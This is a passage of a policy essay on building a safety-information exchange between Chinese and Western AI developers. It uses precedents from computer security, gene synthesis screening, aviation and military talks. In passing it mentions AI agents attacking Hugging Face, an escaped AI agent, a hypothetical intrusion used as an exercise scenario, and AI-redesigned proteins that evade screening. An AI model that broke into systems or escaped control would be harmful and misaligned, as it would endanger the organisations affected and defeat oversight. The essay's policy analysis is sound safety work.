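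Nuclear technology was also mature enough that slow diplomacy could still be useful. The two countries took four years to get from the State Department's 1994 letter to a week-long demonstration, and the methods they demonstrated were still useful by then. By contrast, ChatGPT did not exist four years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. WANO can review a plant every few years because a reactor changes little between visits, but a developer may replace its main model several times in that period. Reviews of how a company reports incidents or controls access to its servers would stay useful longer than reviews of a particular model.

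Plutonium accounting can detect theft because stolen material is missing from the inventory. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. A developer has to monitor who reads the files and how much data leaves its network, which is harder. No inspector could later confirm that every copy had been returned.

Power plant operators had a great advantage over AI developers because most of them did not compete with one another for customers. A plant in Ukraine could not take customers from one in Japan, and most American utilities had a local monopoly when they began inspecting one another. But an accident anywhere could turn voters everywhere against nuclear power, as Italian voters showed in a referendum after Chernobyl. Operators therefore had much to gain from helping the weakest plant and almost nothing to lose. If Anthropic's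 models cause an accident, some of its customers may move to OpenAI or Alibaba the same week. A very large accident might bring strict rules for every developer, but until one happens, each company can hope to profit from a rival's smaller failures.

AI developers have one advantage over the nuclear weapons scientists, because some of their models and papers are public. Before the visits of the 1980s and 1990s, American weapons scientists had seen almost nothing of China's programme, and each side had to start by finding out who worked where. Engineers at OpenAI can already download Zhipu's model, test it and read its designers' papers, so they could spend the first meeting on a specific failure they had found.

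## Precedents in computer security, gene synthesis and aviation

Unlike the nuclear weapons laboratories, a company that shares safety information with foreigners risks losing customers as well as secrets. Several companies have taken that risk between China and the West. Microsoft warns Chinese security firms about flaws in its software, and Huawei let British testers read its source code. Makers of synthetic DNA in America and China screen orders by the same rules, and Boeing's engineers have helped Chinese officials investigate a crash.

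### Early warning of software flaws

Microsoft publishes patches for flaws in its products on the second Tuesday of each month. Attackers can compare a patched program with the old version to find the flaw, then attack customers who have not yet installed the patch. In 2008 Microsoft set up the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which gives makers of security software details of the flaws in advance so that their products can block such attacks from the start.

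According to The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025), at least 19 of the roughly 100 partners were Chinese, including Alibaba and Tencent. So two Chinese frontier developers already receive confidential warnings from an American company, though they receive them as security providers and the warnings are about ordinary software.

Partners sign a confidentiality agreement and may not sell hacking tools. They must show that they can protect Microsoft's data, and they must disclose any duty to report flaws to others. Ten days after each monthly release, they must also tell Microsoft how useful the information was, and after thirty days they must report which flaws their products now block. A partner that collects information but builds nothing with it can lose its place.

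The clearest leak came in March 2012. Two days after Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Windows' remote desktop feature, code that used the flaw to crash computers was circulating publicly. Microsoft acknowledged in *Proof-of-Concept Code Available for MS12-020* (2012) that the code appeared to match what it had sent its partners. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised a data packet he had written. In *MAPP Update*, Wee (2012) announced that Microsoft had expelled a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement. The damage was limited because customers could already install the patch.

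The evidence from 2021 is much weaker. Microsoft told its top tier of partners about flaws in its Exchange email software in February, and hackers began breaking in on a large scale before it released patches on 2 March. The attack reached more than 60,000 email systems, and Microsoft blamed a group backed by the Chinese state. According to a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral, the company's inquiry focused on at least two Chinese partners, but Microsoft never publicly named a leaker. The security company Volexity had seen attackers using the flaws in early January, weeks before Microsoft warned its partners, so a leak could at most explain why the attacks suddenly spread.

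In 2025 the timing of attacks again looked suspicious. Microsoft notified partners of flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and saw the first attacks on 7 July, a day before the patch, as Satter reports in *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*. At least three groups that Microsoft linked to China took part, though the Chinese government denied involvement. The victims included the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons.

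FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from a hawkish Washington think tank, argues that Microsoft's response appears to confirm that Beijing passes the programme's warnings to its hackers. This goes further than the public evidence. Microsoft would not discuss its investigation and may have restricted access as a precaution. The attackers may also have had another source, since a researcher had demonstrated the weakness at a hacking contest in Berlin in May. But 12 of the 19 Chinese partners had agreements to supply information about flaws to a database run by China's Ministry of State Security, which gave Microsoft a strong reason to act.

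The company had already changed its rules in July. The new limits apply to partners in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", a spokesman told Bloomberg in *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). These partners no longer receive sample attack code. By mid-2026 the programme had four tiers:

| Tier | Notice before the patch | Who qualifies |
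|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours, general information only | Partners that must report flaws to their governments |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | New partners without such a duty |
| Advance notification | 5 days | Experienced partners that share threat data |
| Validate | Not published | Invited partners that help test Microsoft's guidance |

Because the limit depends on a partner's legal duties, Microsoft does not have to accuse anyone of leaking. The short notice also helps because China allows two days to report a flaw. A partner that learns of one six hours before the patch can wait until the patch is public to report it and still obey the law, although nothing stops it from reporting sooner.

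Tiers also reduce the number of people who could leak the most dangerous details. If each of 100 partners had a 0.5% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. With ten partners, it would be about 5%.

Expulsion penalises a security firm because losing early warnings puts it behind its competitors, but Microsoft has to know whom to expel. In 2012 Auriemma's packet happened to help with this. A company can make leaks traceable on purpose by watermarking the text, which means sending each partner slightly different wording. Seven places with two possible wordings each give 2⁷ = 128 versions, enough for every partner in the programme. Four such places would be enough for 13 AI developers. A careful leaker could defeat the watermark by rewriting the text.

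Some partners lost their places for reasons unrelated to their conduct in the programme. Microsoft removed Huawei in 2019 and the security company Qihoo 360 in 2020, after the United States imposed export controls on them. Microsoft had named Qihoo 360 as one of its three top contributors in 2019. Other Chinese partners could conclude that good conduct would not protect their own places in the programme.

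AI developers could use similar tiers for incident warnings. Members would have to declare any law that requires them to pass information to a government. This rule should apply to American members too, or Chinese members would see it as a pretext for excluding them. The tiers would work less well for flaws in open-weight models, because early notice depends on a patch that will soon reach most users.

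### Huawei's products in Banbury

Microsoft decides what its partners see, whereas Huawei accepted an arrangement in Britain in which the government chose what to inspect. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in November 2010 in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to examine the Chinese company's equipment for British telephone and internet networks.

Huawei owned the centre, but its 39 staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. They could read Huawei's source code, which was not public. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had the final say over which products they examined. From 2014 an oversight board supervised the work, chaired by a British official with a Huawei executive as deputy. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked each year whether Huawei's headquarters had interfered. The board published a yearly report.

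According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* (2016), the centre's work had given assurance that any risks from Huawei were "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, in its *2017 Annual Report*, which covered 2017–18, the board could offer "only limited assurance" because the testers had found problems in Huawei's engineering.

The 2019 report was harsher still and described serious flaws that Huawei had failed to fix. But the board did not attribute them to Chinese state interference, as Li and Soo report in *UK chides Huawei equipment security flaws, rules out Chinese state*. In 2020 the board disclosed a flaw of "national significance" and had no confidence yet that Huawei could complete its promised reforms, according to Converge Digest's *UK's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation*.

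The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that the centre produced 30 reports the following year despite the pandemic. Huawei made steady progress on particular faults, but the testers saw no overall improvement in the quality of its software. The board adopted this text unanimously, so the Huawei executive on it agreed to these findings. Evidently, a company can sit on a board that criticises it without being able to soften the findings much.

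Reading source code is useful only if the same code runs in the network. To check this, testers build the program from the source code themselves and compare it, bit by bit, with the one Huawei ships. Differences in tools or settings can make the two programs differ even when nobody has tampered with them, and the board was still reporting progress on this work ten years after the centre opened. Testers of AI models who use a company's online service instead of downloaded weights also face the question of whether the version they examine is the one in use.

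Britain excluded Huawei from its 5G networks despite the centre's openness. In January 2020 the British government decided to let the company supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of these networks. In May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. The NCSC then advised that it could no longer be confident about the security of Huawei's future products, which would need different chips. In July the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and gave them until the end of 2027 to remove what they had already installed.

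Inspections in Banbury could not have settled that dispute, because testers could judge whether a product was well made but not whether Beijing might one day order Huawei to misuse it or whether Washington would cut off its suppliers. The published faults also gave Huawei's opponents better evidence. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), a note by an American law firm, says the 2019 report bolstered concerns US officials had already raised.

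Huawei could fairly complain that its European rivals, Nokia and Ericsson, had no comparable centre, so outsiders knew far more about the flaws in Huawei's code than in anyone else's. An AI developer that opened its models to foreign testers would risk the same uneven exposure, and its managers would probably refuse unless competitors accepted the same tests. The centre still did its main job, since it showed Britain real weaknesses in its networks and gave ministers better information for their decisions.

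### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order. A customer submits a DNA sequence online and receives the molecule by post, usually for harmless research. In 2006 a Guardian reporter had a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). A short segment cannot make anyone ill, but the delivery showed how little the suppliers checked.

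Five competitors founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in November 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol. One of them was GenScript, which began in New Jersey and does much of its manufacturing in Nanjing. BGI, a large genomics company in Shenzhen, joined later. The protocol therefore covers direct competitors on both sides of the Pacific, making it the closest of these cases to an agreement between AI developers.

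A member handles an order in roughly this way:

1. Software compares the complete sequence with the consortium's database of regulated pathogens and with large public databases, as ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* describes.
2. If the software finds a match, a biologist examines it. Dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless relatives, so most matches are innocent.
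3. The company checks who the customer is and, for a sensitive order, whether the customer has a legitimate use for it.
4. It refuses an order it cannot justify and reports suspicious ones to the authorities.
5. It keeps records, so that investigators can trace an order years later.

The customer check matters because a vaccine laboratory and a terrorist might order the same gene. AI developers have a similar problem with requests about biology or hacking. They could compare their methods for verifying users without revealing to each other who the users are.

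A common rule also reduces the competitive disadvantage of screening, because a company that screens alone pays for the biologists and loses the customers it refuses to its rivals. In 2009 the five founders had about 80% of the market, according to European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009). The consortium had 23 members by 2022, and AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) says it represents the majority of the world's capacity. Even at 80%, a determined customer could take an order to another supplier. Screening remains voluntary for many companies, and those that skip it can charge less.

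There is little evidence on how well members screen. EBRC reports that a company must show it can screen orders when it joins, but the consortium does not require another test afterwards. A member could keep its membership with software that is ten years out of date. *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes a trial set of sequences for measuring accuracy, which a consortium working group has since built with help from four developers of screening tools. The group found that experts can disagree about which sequences count as dangerous. This work is useful, but the industry was assessing itself.

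Outsiders have found serious gaps in screening. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that, with the FBI's approval, they had ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, using simple methods to disguise the orders. Of those companies, 36 sent the material. In the companies' defense, selling such fragments was legal and the buyers were biosecurity researchers, but good screening should still have led to more questions about the disguised orders.

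In October 2025, Microsoft scientists reported a more encouraging test in Science. They had used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that the genes looked unfamiliar to screening software, and several tools missed many of the redesigned versions. They told the toolmakers about the flaw in confidence and worked with them for months on a fix before publishing. The improved tools caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins that seemed most likely to work. The scientists gave the most sensitive data to a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, which decides who may see it.

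That exchange combined the confidential warning used in computer security with an intermediary that controls access. It depended on makers of competing tools admitting that their products had failed, which they could do because they all had the same problem and could admit it together. AI developers could copy this approach when a researcher finds a way around a safeguard that several of them use.

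The consortium has stayed together despite American suspicion of China. The US government put BGI subsidiaries on the Entity List in 2020 and 2023, but membership mainly involves following a published protocol, which export rules don't restrict. Members don't routinely share customers' orders with one another. This keeps the arrangement legally simple, but it also means that two members may each receive half of a suspicious order and never find out.

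### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

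The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by inviting pilots to report mistakes. Many hesitated because the FAA could take away their licences. So in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers send NASA reports of what went wrong. Analysts may phone the sender with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details from the report and return to the sender the part of the form that identifies them. They warn airlines or the FAA about urgent dangers and add the anonymous report to a public database. NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

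The FAA will not fine a pilot or suspend their licence over an unintentional violation if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days, so a pilot who misheard an altitude has good reason to report it. The FAA can still record the violation, and the protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

An AI exchange could adopt this by taking reports from engineers as well as companies. The frontier developers employ thousands of engineers, so an individual who filed a report would be much harder to identify than a company. But NASA's promise works because the FAA supports it. An intermediary in Singapore or Geneva could hide a name, but it could not stop an American company from suing an employee or a Chinese ministry from investigating one. Each government would have to protect the people in its own country who file reports. The method is already familiar in China, where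 the Civil Aviation University of China has run a confidential reporting system for Chinese aviation since the 2000s.

### Accident findings and the China Eastern crash

Countries exchange the findings of aircraft accident investigations under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention of 1944, a treaty that both the United States and China have joined. The country where an aircraft crashed leads the investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may each send a representative, who can bring technical advisers from the manufacturer.

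These advisers are usually the people who understand the machine best. The rules therefore bring company engineers into an official investigation without putting the company in charge. The US–China talks on AI still have no such arrangement. If a Chinese developer's agents broke into an American company, a similar rule would let American officials lead the inquiry while the developer's engineers took part as advisers to a Chinese official.

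Annex 13 investigations are meant to prevent accidents, and blame is handled in separate proceedings. American law also bars people who sue over a crash from using the US safety board's official report as evidence. A similar rule might persuade AI companies' lawyers to allow fuller incident reports. It would need limits, since victims of an AI incident deserve a way to learn the facts and claim damages.

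The lead country should send a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one within a year if it can. If it needs longer, it should issue a public statement on each anniversary. No international court fines a country that fails to do so.

China's record under these rules is better than its critics tend to assume. After a Brazilian-built jet crashed at Yichun in north-east China in August 2010, China published its final report in less than two years and put much of the blame on the captain. Its airlines then went more than eleven years without a fatal crash of a passenger jet. In March 2019, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX abroad, China was the first country to ground the aircraft. The FAA later invited officials from China and eight other foreign authorities to review how it had approved the plane's flight controls, even though the approval was an embarrassing failure and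 the United States and China were fighting a trade war.

The investigation of the China Eastern crash went less well. On 21 March 2022 a Boeing 737-800 flying from Kunming to Guangzhou fell almost vertically into a hillside, killing all 132 people on board. American investigators went to China within two weeks, with advisers from Boeing and the engine maker, and their laboratory in Washington helped recover data from the damaged cockpit voice recorder. On 20 April China issued a summary of its preliminary report, which mentioned no fault in the aircraft and no problem with the crew's qualifications.

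In May 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that, according to people familiar with American officials' early assessment, someone in the cockpit had put the plane into its dive. Annex 13 bars foreign participants from releasing such findings without the lead country's permission, so this was apparently a leak from the American side. China gave no cause in its 2023 and 2024 statements, and had not published a final report three years after the crash.

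The technical exchange worked even though no public explanation appeared. American investigators and Boeing learned enough to judge whether other 737s were in danger, and neither the FAA nor China ordered an urgent repair. If the cause was a deliberate act, engineers elsewhere had less to fix, though airlines would still have wanted to know what might have prevented it. The families have the strongest complaint, since they have no official explanation of why their relatives died.

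As with COVID-19, foreign experts got useful technical facts while Chinese officials withheld other information. American participants in an AI exchange would have to protect confidential information better, because a single leak to a newspaper could give Beijing a reason to share less next time.

### The cases compared

| Case | What participants shared | What leaked | How breaches were punished | Did it survive? |
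|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's programme | Details of flaws before a patch | Attack code in 2012; suspected leaks in 2021 and 2025 | One expulsion; later, less access for firms with reporting duties | Yes, with stricter tiers |
| Huawei centre | Source code and equipment | No known leak | Public criticism of poor engineering | Still running in 2021, after the 5G ban |
| Gene synthesis consortium | Screening rules and a pathogen database | No known leak | No publicly known expulsion | Yes, since 2009 |
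| Confidential aviation reports | Mistakes and near misses | No reporter's name, according to NASA | No protection for crimes or deliberate violations | Yes, since 1976 |
| Accident investigations | Recorder data and technical findings | Early China Eastern findings in 2022 | No formal penalty known | Yes, though the China Eastern report is overdue |

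## What keeps a dialogue going

The American and Chinese weapons laboratories stopped working together after about five years, while power plant operators have kept inspecting one another since 1989. An exchange between AI developers could easily end as early as the laboratories' collaboration did. To tell whether it had lasted, outsiders would need a definition of "sustained" with criteria they could check.

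A dialogue can reasonably be considered lasting if it meets four conditions. First, the developers meet at least twice a year for two years and set each date at the previous meeting. Second, every company names two engineers whom the others can contact. If each engineer has a 25% chance of changing jobs in a year, the chance of a company losing both is only about 6%. Third, the group finishes a joint task between meetings, such as a test or a comparison of reports. Fourth, after at least one political crisis, the next meeting takes place no more than six months late. No known contact between Chinese and international developers comes close to meeting all four conditions.

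### Ships, aircraft and unanswered telephones

The American and Chinese armed forces have long tried to keep talking. In January 1998 the US Department of Defense and China's Ministry of National Defense signed the *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety*, usually called the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It deals with dangerous encounters between the two countries' ships and aircraft. Admirals or generals lead the annual meetings, which normally last two or three days, and the countries take turns hosting. Working groups of experts study particular problems and report back. Each side pays its own costs. The details stay confidential, but the heads of delegation sign a summary that they may release. Either side can leave with three months' notice.

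The talks have a narrow scope. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command says they "are not designed to resolve areas of disagreement" between the two forces, so officers can discuss how close a fighter jet should fly to a patrol plane without first settling who owns the sea below.

But the meetings were irregular from the start. The one in April 2002 was only the third annual meeting in more than four years, according to the Office of International Information Programs (2002), a US government information service. NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and a collision between an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter in 2001 probably explain much of the delay. The talks stopped again after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Beijing suspended them and other exchanges in protest (The Washington Times, 2024).

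After a video meeting in December 2021, the American and Chinese officers did not meet again until April 2024, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024). In the autumn of 2023, while the talks were suspended, the Pentagon accused Chinese pilots of many risky manoeuvres near American and allied aircraft. The talks were therefore unavailable when the officers had most to discuss. They resumed only after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to restart direct military contact. Eighteen officials from each side then met in Honolulu, CNN (2024) reported.

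Since then the talks have held up better. The next meeting was in Shandong in November 2024, although China refused a separate defence meeting that autumn over American arms sales to Taiwan. Nghiên cứu Biển Đông, a Vietnamese website about the South China Sea, mentions critics who expect little from a non-binding agreement that either side can suspend. By November 2025 the US military was calling the meetings semi-annual, and Heraldez (2025), in *The United States Indo-Pacific Command hosted representatives from the People's Liberation Army*, describes them as discussions "between operators". In 2026 the two sides met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in November, where they agreed on topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The Shanghai meeting began three days after Washington announced its new chip restrictions.

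The maritime talks now meet the first three conditions fairly well, but they failed the crisis test in 2022. They show that an exchange can recover if its rules and working groups still exist when politicians change their minds. The nuclear weapons laboratories had no such rules or groups to return to after 1999.

Hotlines between China and the United States have failed in at least three crises. Elmgren and Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the 1999 US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the 2001 collision between American and Chinese military aircraft. The two defence ministries have a separate Defense Telephone Link, but calls require 48 hours' notice. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his counterpart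 on it. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes that the Chinese military did not connect the call.

A hotline may go unused for years and then be needed when relations are at their worst, and refusing to answer is an easy way to show anger. An AI incident channel would have the same problem if its staff had never spoken before the first emergency. A private exchange between developers has a small advantage because suspending it sends a weaker political signal than cancelling a meeting of generals. But if either government told its companies to stop talking, they would almost certainly obey.

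### The proposal for a standing dialogue

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, has used this history to design a dialogue between the two governments. Godek and Elmgren conclude that Washington and Beijing can sustain talks when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some practical or strategic value in taking part. Under their proposal, the governments would agree on definitions, routinely share information about risks and domestic rules, set procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would supervise subgroups and introduce the work in phases. Companies would take part only through the subgroups, so the dialogue would still be between states.

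Elmgren and Koh, also at IAPS, focus on the incident channel, which they want civilian agencies to run because military contacts are often among the first that China suspends. One option is to pair the State Department and CAISI, the American testing centre, with China's foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration. Staff would exchange routine messages to keep the channel ready for an emergency. Notification would be voluntary and limited to technical facts. Hostile acts that one state blames on the other would be handled elsewhere. That limit is sensible, because an engineer who reports an escaped AI agent should not have to argue about espionage at the same time.

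China has sometimes demanded concessions for joining such arrangements. Elmgren and Koh's strongest argument is that the best protection is for both governments to fear AI incidents about equally, because if only one is afraid, the other can demand concessions. They see signs of this shared fear in Washington's reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model and in China's 2025 emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

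Others have reached similar conclusions. Before the two governments' first AI meeting in Geneva, CNAS's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024) called for regular, structured talks. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, three American researchers who visited China in spring 2026 to discuss loss of control, also found a basis for structured dialogue (*Ahead of Beijing*, 2026). This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Karson Elmgren co-wrote both IAPS proposals and went on the trip.

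The official dialogue does not yet match the design. It has had no calendar of its own, and its plans have mostly followed the Trump-Xi summits. Nobody has publicly confirmed that its November session took place. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, complains that China has not published a clear agenda, which leaves the United States to shape most of the proposed topics.

Preparation matters too. In Brookings' podcast, Ryan Hass, who worked on China policy in the Obama White House, calls the 2024 Geneva talks "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations. He has also taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, where he says some meetings seemed to achieve nothing before progress came in a jump. A company that judged an exchange by its first two meetings might therefore leave too early.

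### Why another meeting makes cheating less attractive

A simple model from game theory helps explain why regularity matters. Two developers exchange warnings in each round. Either can cheat, for example by reading the other's warnings and hiding its own failures. Let R be a developer's gain from a round in which both cooperate, T its gain from cheating while the other cooperates, and P its gain once both have stopped cooperating, where T > R > P. After one developer cheats, the other never cooperates again.

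Let δ be the chance that there will be another round. A company that always cooperates can expect

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A company that cheats now gets T once and P in any later round, or

T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as cheating when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. Suppose a race between the companies raises T to 11 because a month gained by defecting could decide who leads the market. The threshold is then 8/10, or 0.8. The table gives the expected totals.

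| Chance of another round | Always cooperate | Cheat when T = 5 | Cheat when T = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 11.7 |
| 0.7 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 13.3 |
| 0.9 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 20.0 |

At 0.7, a company does better by being honest in ordinary times but worse in a race, because the temptation to be dishonest is greater in a race. Its partner and its lawyers are the same in both cases.

Frequent meetings help sustain cooperation. Suppose the exchange has a 60% chance of surviving any given year. If the companies meet once a year, δ is 0.6, below the threshold of 0.8 needed during a race. If they meet every three months and share a quarter as much each time, T, R and P all shrink in proportion, so the threshold doesn't change. But δ, the chance of reaching the next meeting, rises to 0.6^(1/4), or about 0.88, so cooperation holds. This works only if each meeting puts less at stake, because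 later meetings can't protect a company that has already handed over its most valuable secret.

A known final date puts a dialogue at risk. If both companies know that the December meeting will be their last, neither has a reason to be honest in it. Both can foresee this, so they also lose their reason to be honest in September, and so on back to the first meeting. Companies that agree to a one-year trial should therefore decide whether to extend it well before the year ends.

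In the model, everyone notices cheating before the next round. Developers can hide failures for much longer, as OpenAI's silence about its early warning signs suggests. If a cheat goes unnoticed for two rounds, the condition becomes δ² ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), and the thresholds rise to about 0.71 and 0.89. Partners can also mistake honest delays for cheating, because a warning delayed by legal review looks the same as one deliberately hidden. A partner who permanently stops sharing after one silence will therefore end many honest exchanges, so companies should ask for an explanation before they stop.

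The model also has only two players, who decide for themselves whether to continue. In practice, governments can end an exchange because of Taiwan or an election, even if the engineers have cooperated. The companies may also care more about the gap between them than about their own gains, in which case the leader could see even an equal exchange as a loss.

The model underestimates how readily companies would cooperate on some subjects. If a warning about escaped agents also protects its sender, T may be no larger than R. The threshold then falls to zero or below, and the companies would cooperate even if they expected never to meet again. This is a good reason to begin the dialogue with containment.

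### Who could stand between the companies

An intermediary could schedule the meetings as well as handle reports. It would need access to engineers, enough independence to withstand pressure from any one company, and the tolerance of both governments.

| Candidate | Access | Independence | Acceptable to Washington | Acceptable to Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | Strong in China, some contact with OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Not a developer, but works with Zhipu and under Chinese law | As a convener, probably not with secrets | Probably |
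| Frontier Model Forum | Strong with its American members | An association of developers | Yes | Unlikely as sole host |
| Singapore | Brings experts from both sides together | A third government with ties to both | Yes | Probably, though less surely since November |
| CAISI and AISI | CAISI has agreements to test American models before release | Parts of their governments | Yes | As counterparts, not as hosts |
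| China AI Safety and Development Association | Through its member institutes | Unclear tie to the government | As a counterpart, not as a host | Yes |
| New neutral testing body | None at first | Potentially the best | Depends on its staff and rules | Depends on its staff and rules |

The Chinese association presents itself as China's version of an AI safety institute, but its main job is to represent China abroad, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. They found little sign that it tests models, though some members do, including Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, and its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. It could get permission for a meeting more easily than most Chinese bodies. The association mainly talks about models, so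 it would be an uneven partner for CAISI, which tests them.

A new neutral body sounds attractive because both governments dominate this list in one way or another, but it would take years to set up and probably shouldn't come first. It could keep the test questions and run them on models from both countries, much as an organisation in Geneva controls access to sensitive biosecurity data. To do that, it would have to hire engineers whom both governments trusted and persuade companies to show it something valuable. Moving the work to Singapore or Geneva would not remove the legal limits either, since an American test question that needs a licence to reach Zhipu would still need one if sent through a third country.

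A pair of intermediaries is more practical. Concordia AI could deal with the Chinese developers and the Frontier Model Forum with the American ones, with meetings in Singapore or Geneva. Each would receive reports from its own side, remove the names and send them to the other. Neither Beijing nor Washington would have to trust a foreign organisation with its companies' raw reports. The Forum would need to keep this work strictly separate from its members' efforts to detect distillation, and Mistral, which is not a member, would have to either agree to use the Forum or report directly. Either intermediary could block the whole exchange, so the companies' named engineers should also have one another's phone numbers.

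### A first year

No published plan describes a full year of work between Chinese and international developers. The programme below draws on proposals for government talks where possible, and the rest is illustrative.

| Months | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Agree on definitions and compare published test methods | Published proposals for governments, adapted to companies |
| 4 to 6 | Run one common test separately, on released models | Illustration |
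| 7 | Explain the differences in writing | Illustration |
| 8 and 9 | Hold an incident exercise | Routine use of the channel is a published proposal; the exercise is an illustration |
| 10 | Decide whether to renew | Renewal is a published proposal; the date is an illustration |
| 12 | Publish a one-page summary | Illustration, modelled on the maritime agreement |

Four companies would be enough to begin with, such as ByteDance, Zhipu, Mistral and one American developer. For the first six months they would use only published material, so that Zhipu could take part despite being on the Entity List.

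Godek and Elmgren's first task, agreeing on shared definitions, also suits companies. Their engineers could each classify ten published cases separately as incidents, near misses or neither. If they agreed on eight, they could spend the meeting on the other two. MacCarthy and Schonander likewise want the official talks to remain a modest exchange of technical practice, with technical experts in the room and export controls off the agenda.

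Kimmel's research suggests a subject for the common test. He asked seven former American officials and six people from unofficial talks or AI safety work to rate twelve topics for a government dialogue. The former officials thought productive talks were more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The sample is tiny and comes from Kimmel's contacts and their referrals, but the views of seven people who have negotiated with China are worth considering. Biological, chemical and similar threats scored highest when he combined feasibility with importance, but they are too sensitive for a first test between companies.

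The companies could therefore choose 40 publicly known flaws in open-source programs, all repaired long ago, and ask their models to find and fix them. Every model would get the same number of attempts. Each company would also run the test on the same open-weight model, so any difference between those scores would come from luck or from how the teams ran the test. The engineers would learn whether they could trust each other's measurements, which they need to know before they compare anything more serious.

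The incident exercise would test people more than models. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) has a section headed "Response capacity exists on paper only", and an exercise is the easiest way to find out whether that is true of a new channel. The companies would know the month but not the day. The intermediaries would tell them that an unknown agent had broken into an invented hospital supplier in a third country, and attach a made-up list of accounts and internet addresses. Each company would search a practice copy of its logs and say within 24 hours whether it had found a match. The company that found one would file a report within three days using the agreed fields. On the second day, a correction would contradict part of the first message.

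After the exercise, the group would measure how long someone with authority took to reply, and check whether the Chinese and English versions of the report meant the same thing and whether anyone had followed the advice. If the reply took 60 hours because two lawyers were on holiday, that would be embarrassing, but the companies could then name deputies and repeat the exercise the next year during a national holiday.

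Short monthly test messages would serve the same purpose for the channel as the routine exchanges Elmgren and Koh want for a government one. The companies should also agree at the start on how to handle a political crisis. They could meet by video instead of cancelling, limit the agenda to unresolved safety warnings, and send only their named engineers.

### When to stop

Companies need to be able to leave an exchange to protect themselves against a dishonest partner, but the exchange will not last if they leave after every quarrel. Their reasons for leaving should therefore be specific enough to write down in advance.

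Any company should stop sharing at once if another uses the exchange to collect training data, knowingly files a false report, or passes on an unfixed flaw to anyone who might exploit it. Technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that whether a government incident channel lasted would depend on how it protected sensitive information. The same is surely true of a channel between companies. If information leaks to a newspaper, companies should investigate before they stop sharing, since the source might be an official or an engineer acting alone.

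An American developer would also have good reason to leave if it had sent warnings for a year and received nothing useful in return, or if its Chinese partner ran a large distillation campaign while sending engineers to the meetings. A Chinese developer would have good reason to leave if the meetings kept returning to demands that it slow down or stop publishing weights, or if Americans used its admission of a failure to argue for sanctions. Both should stop if, after a year, no participant can name one thing it has changed because of the dialogue.

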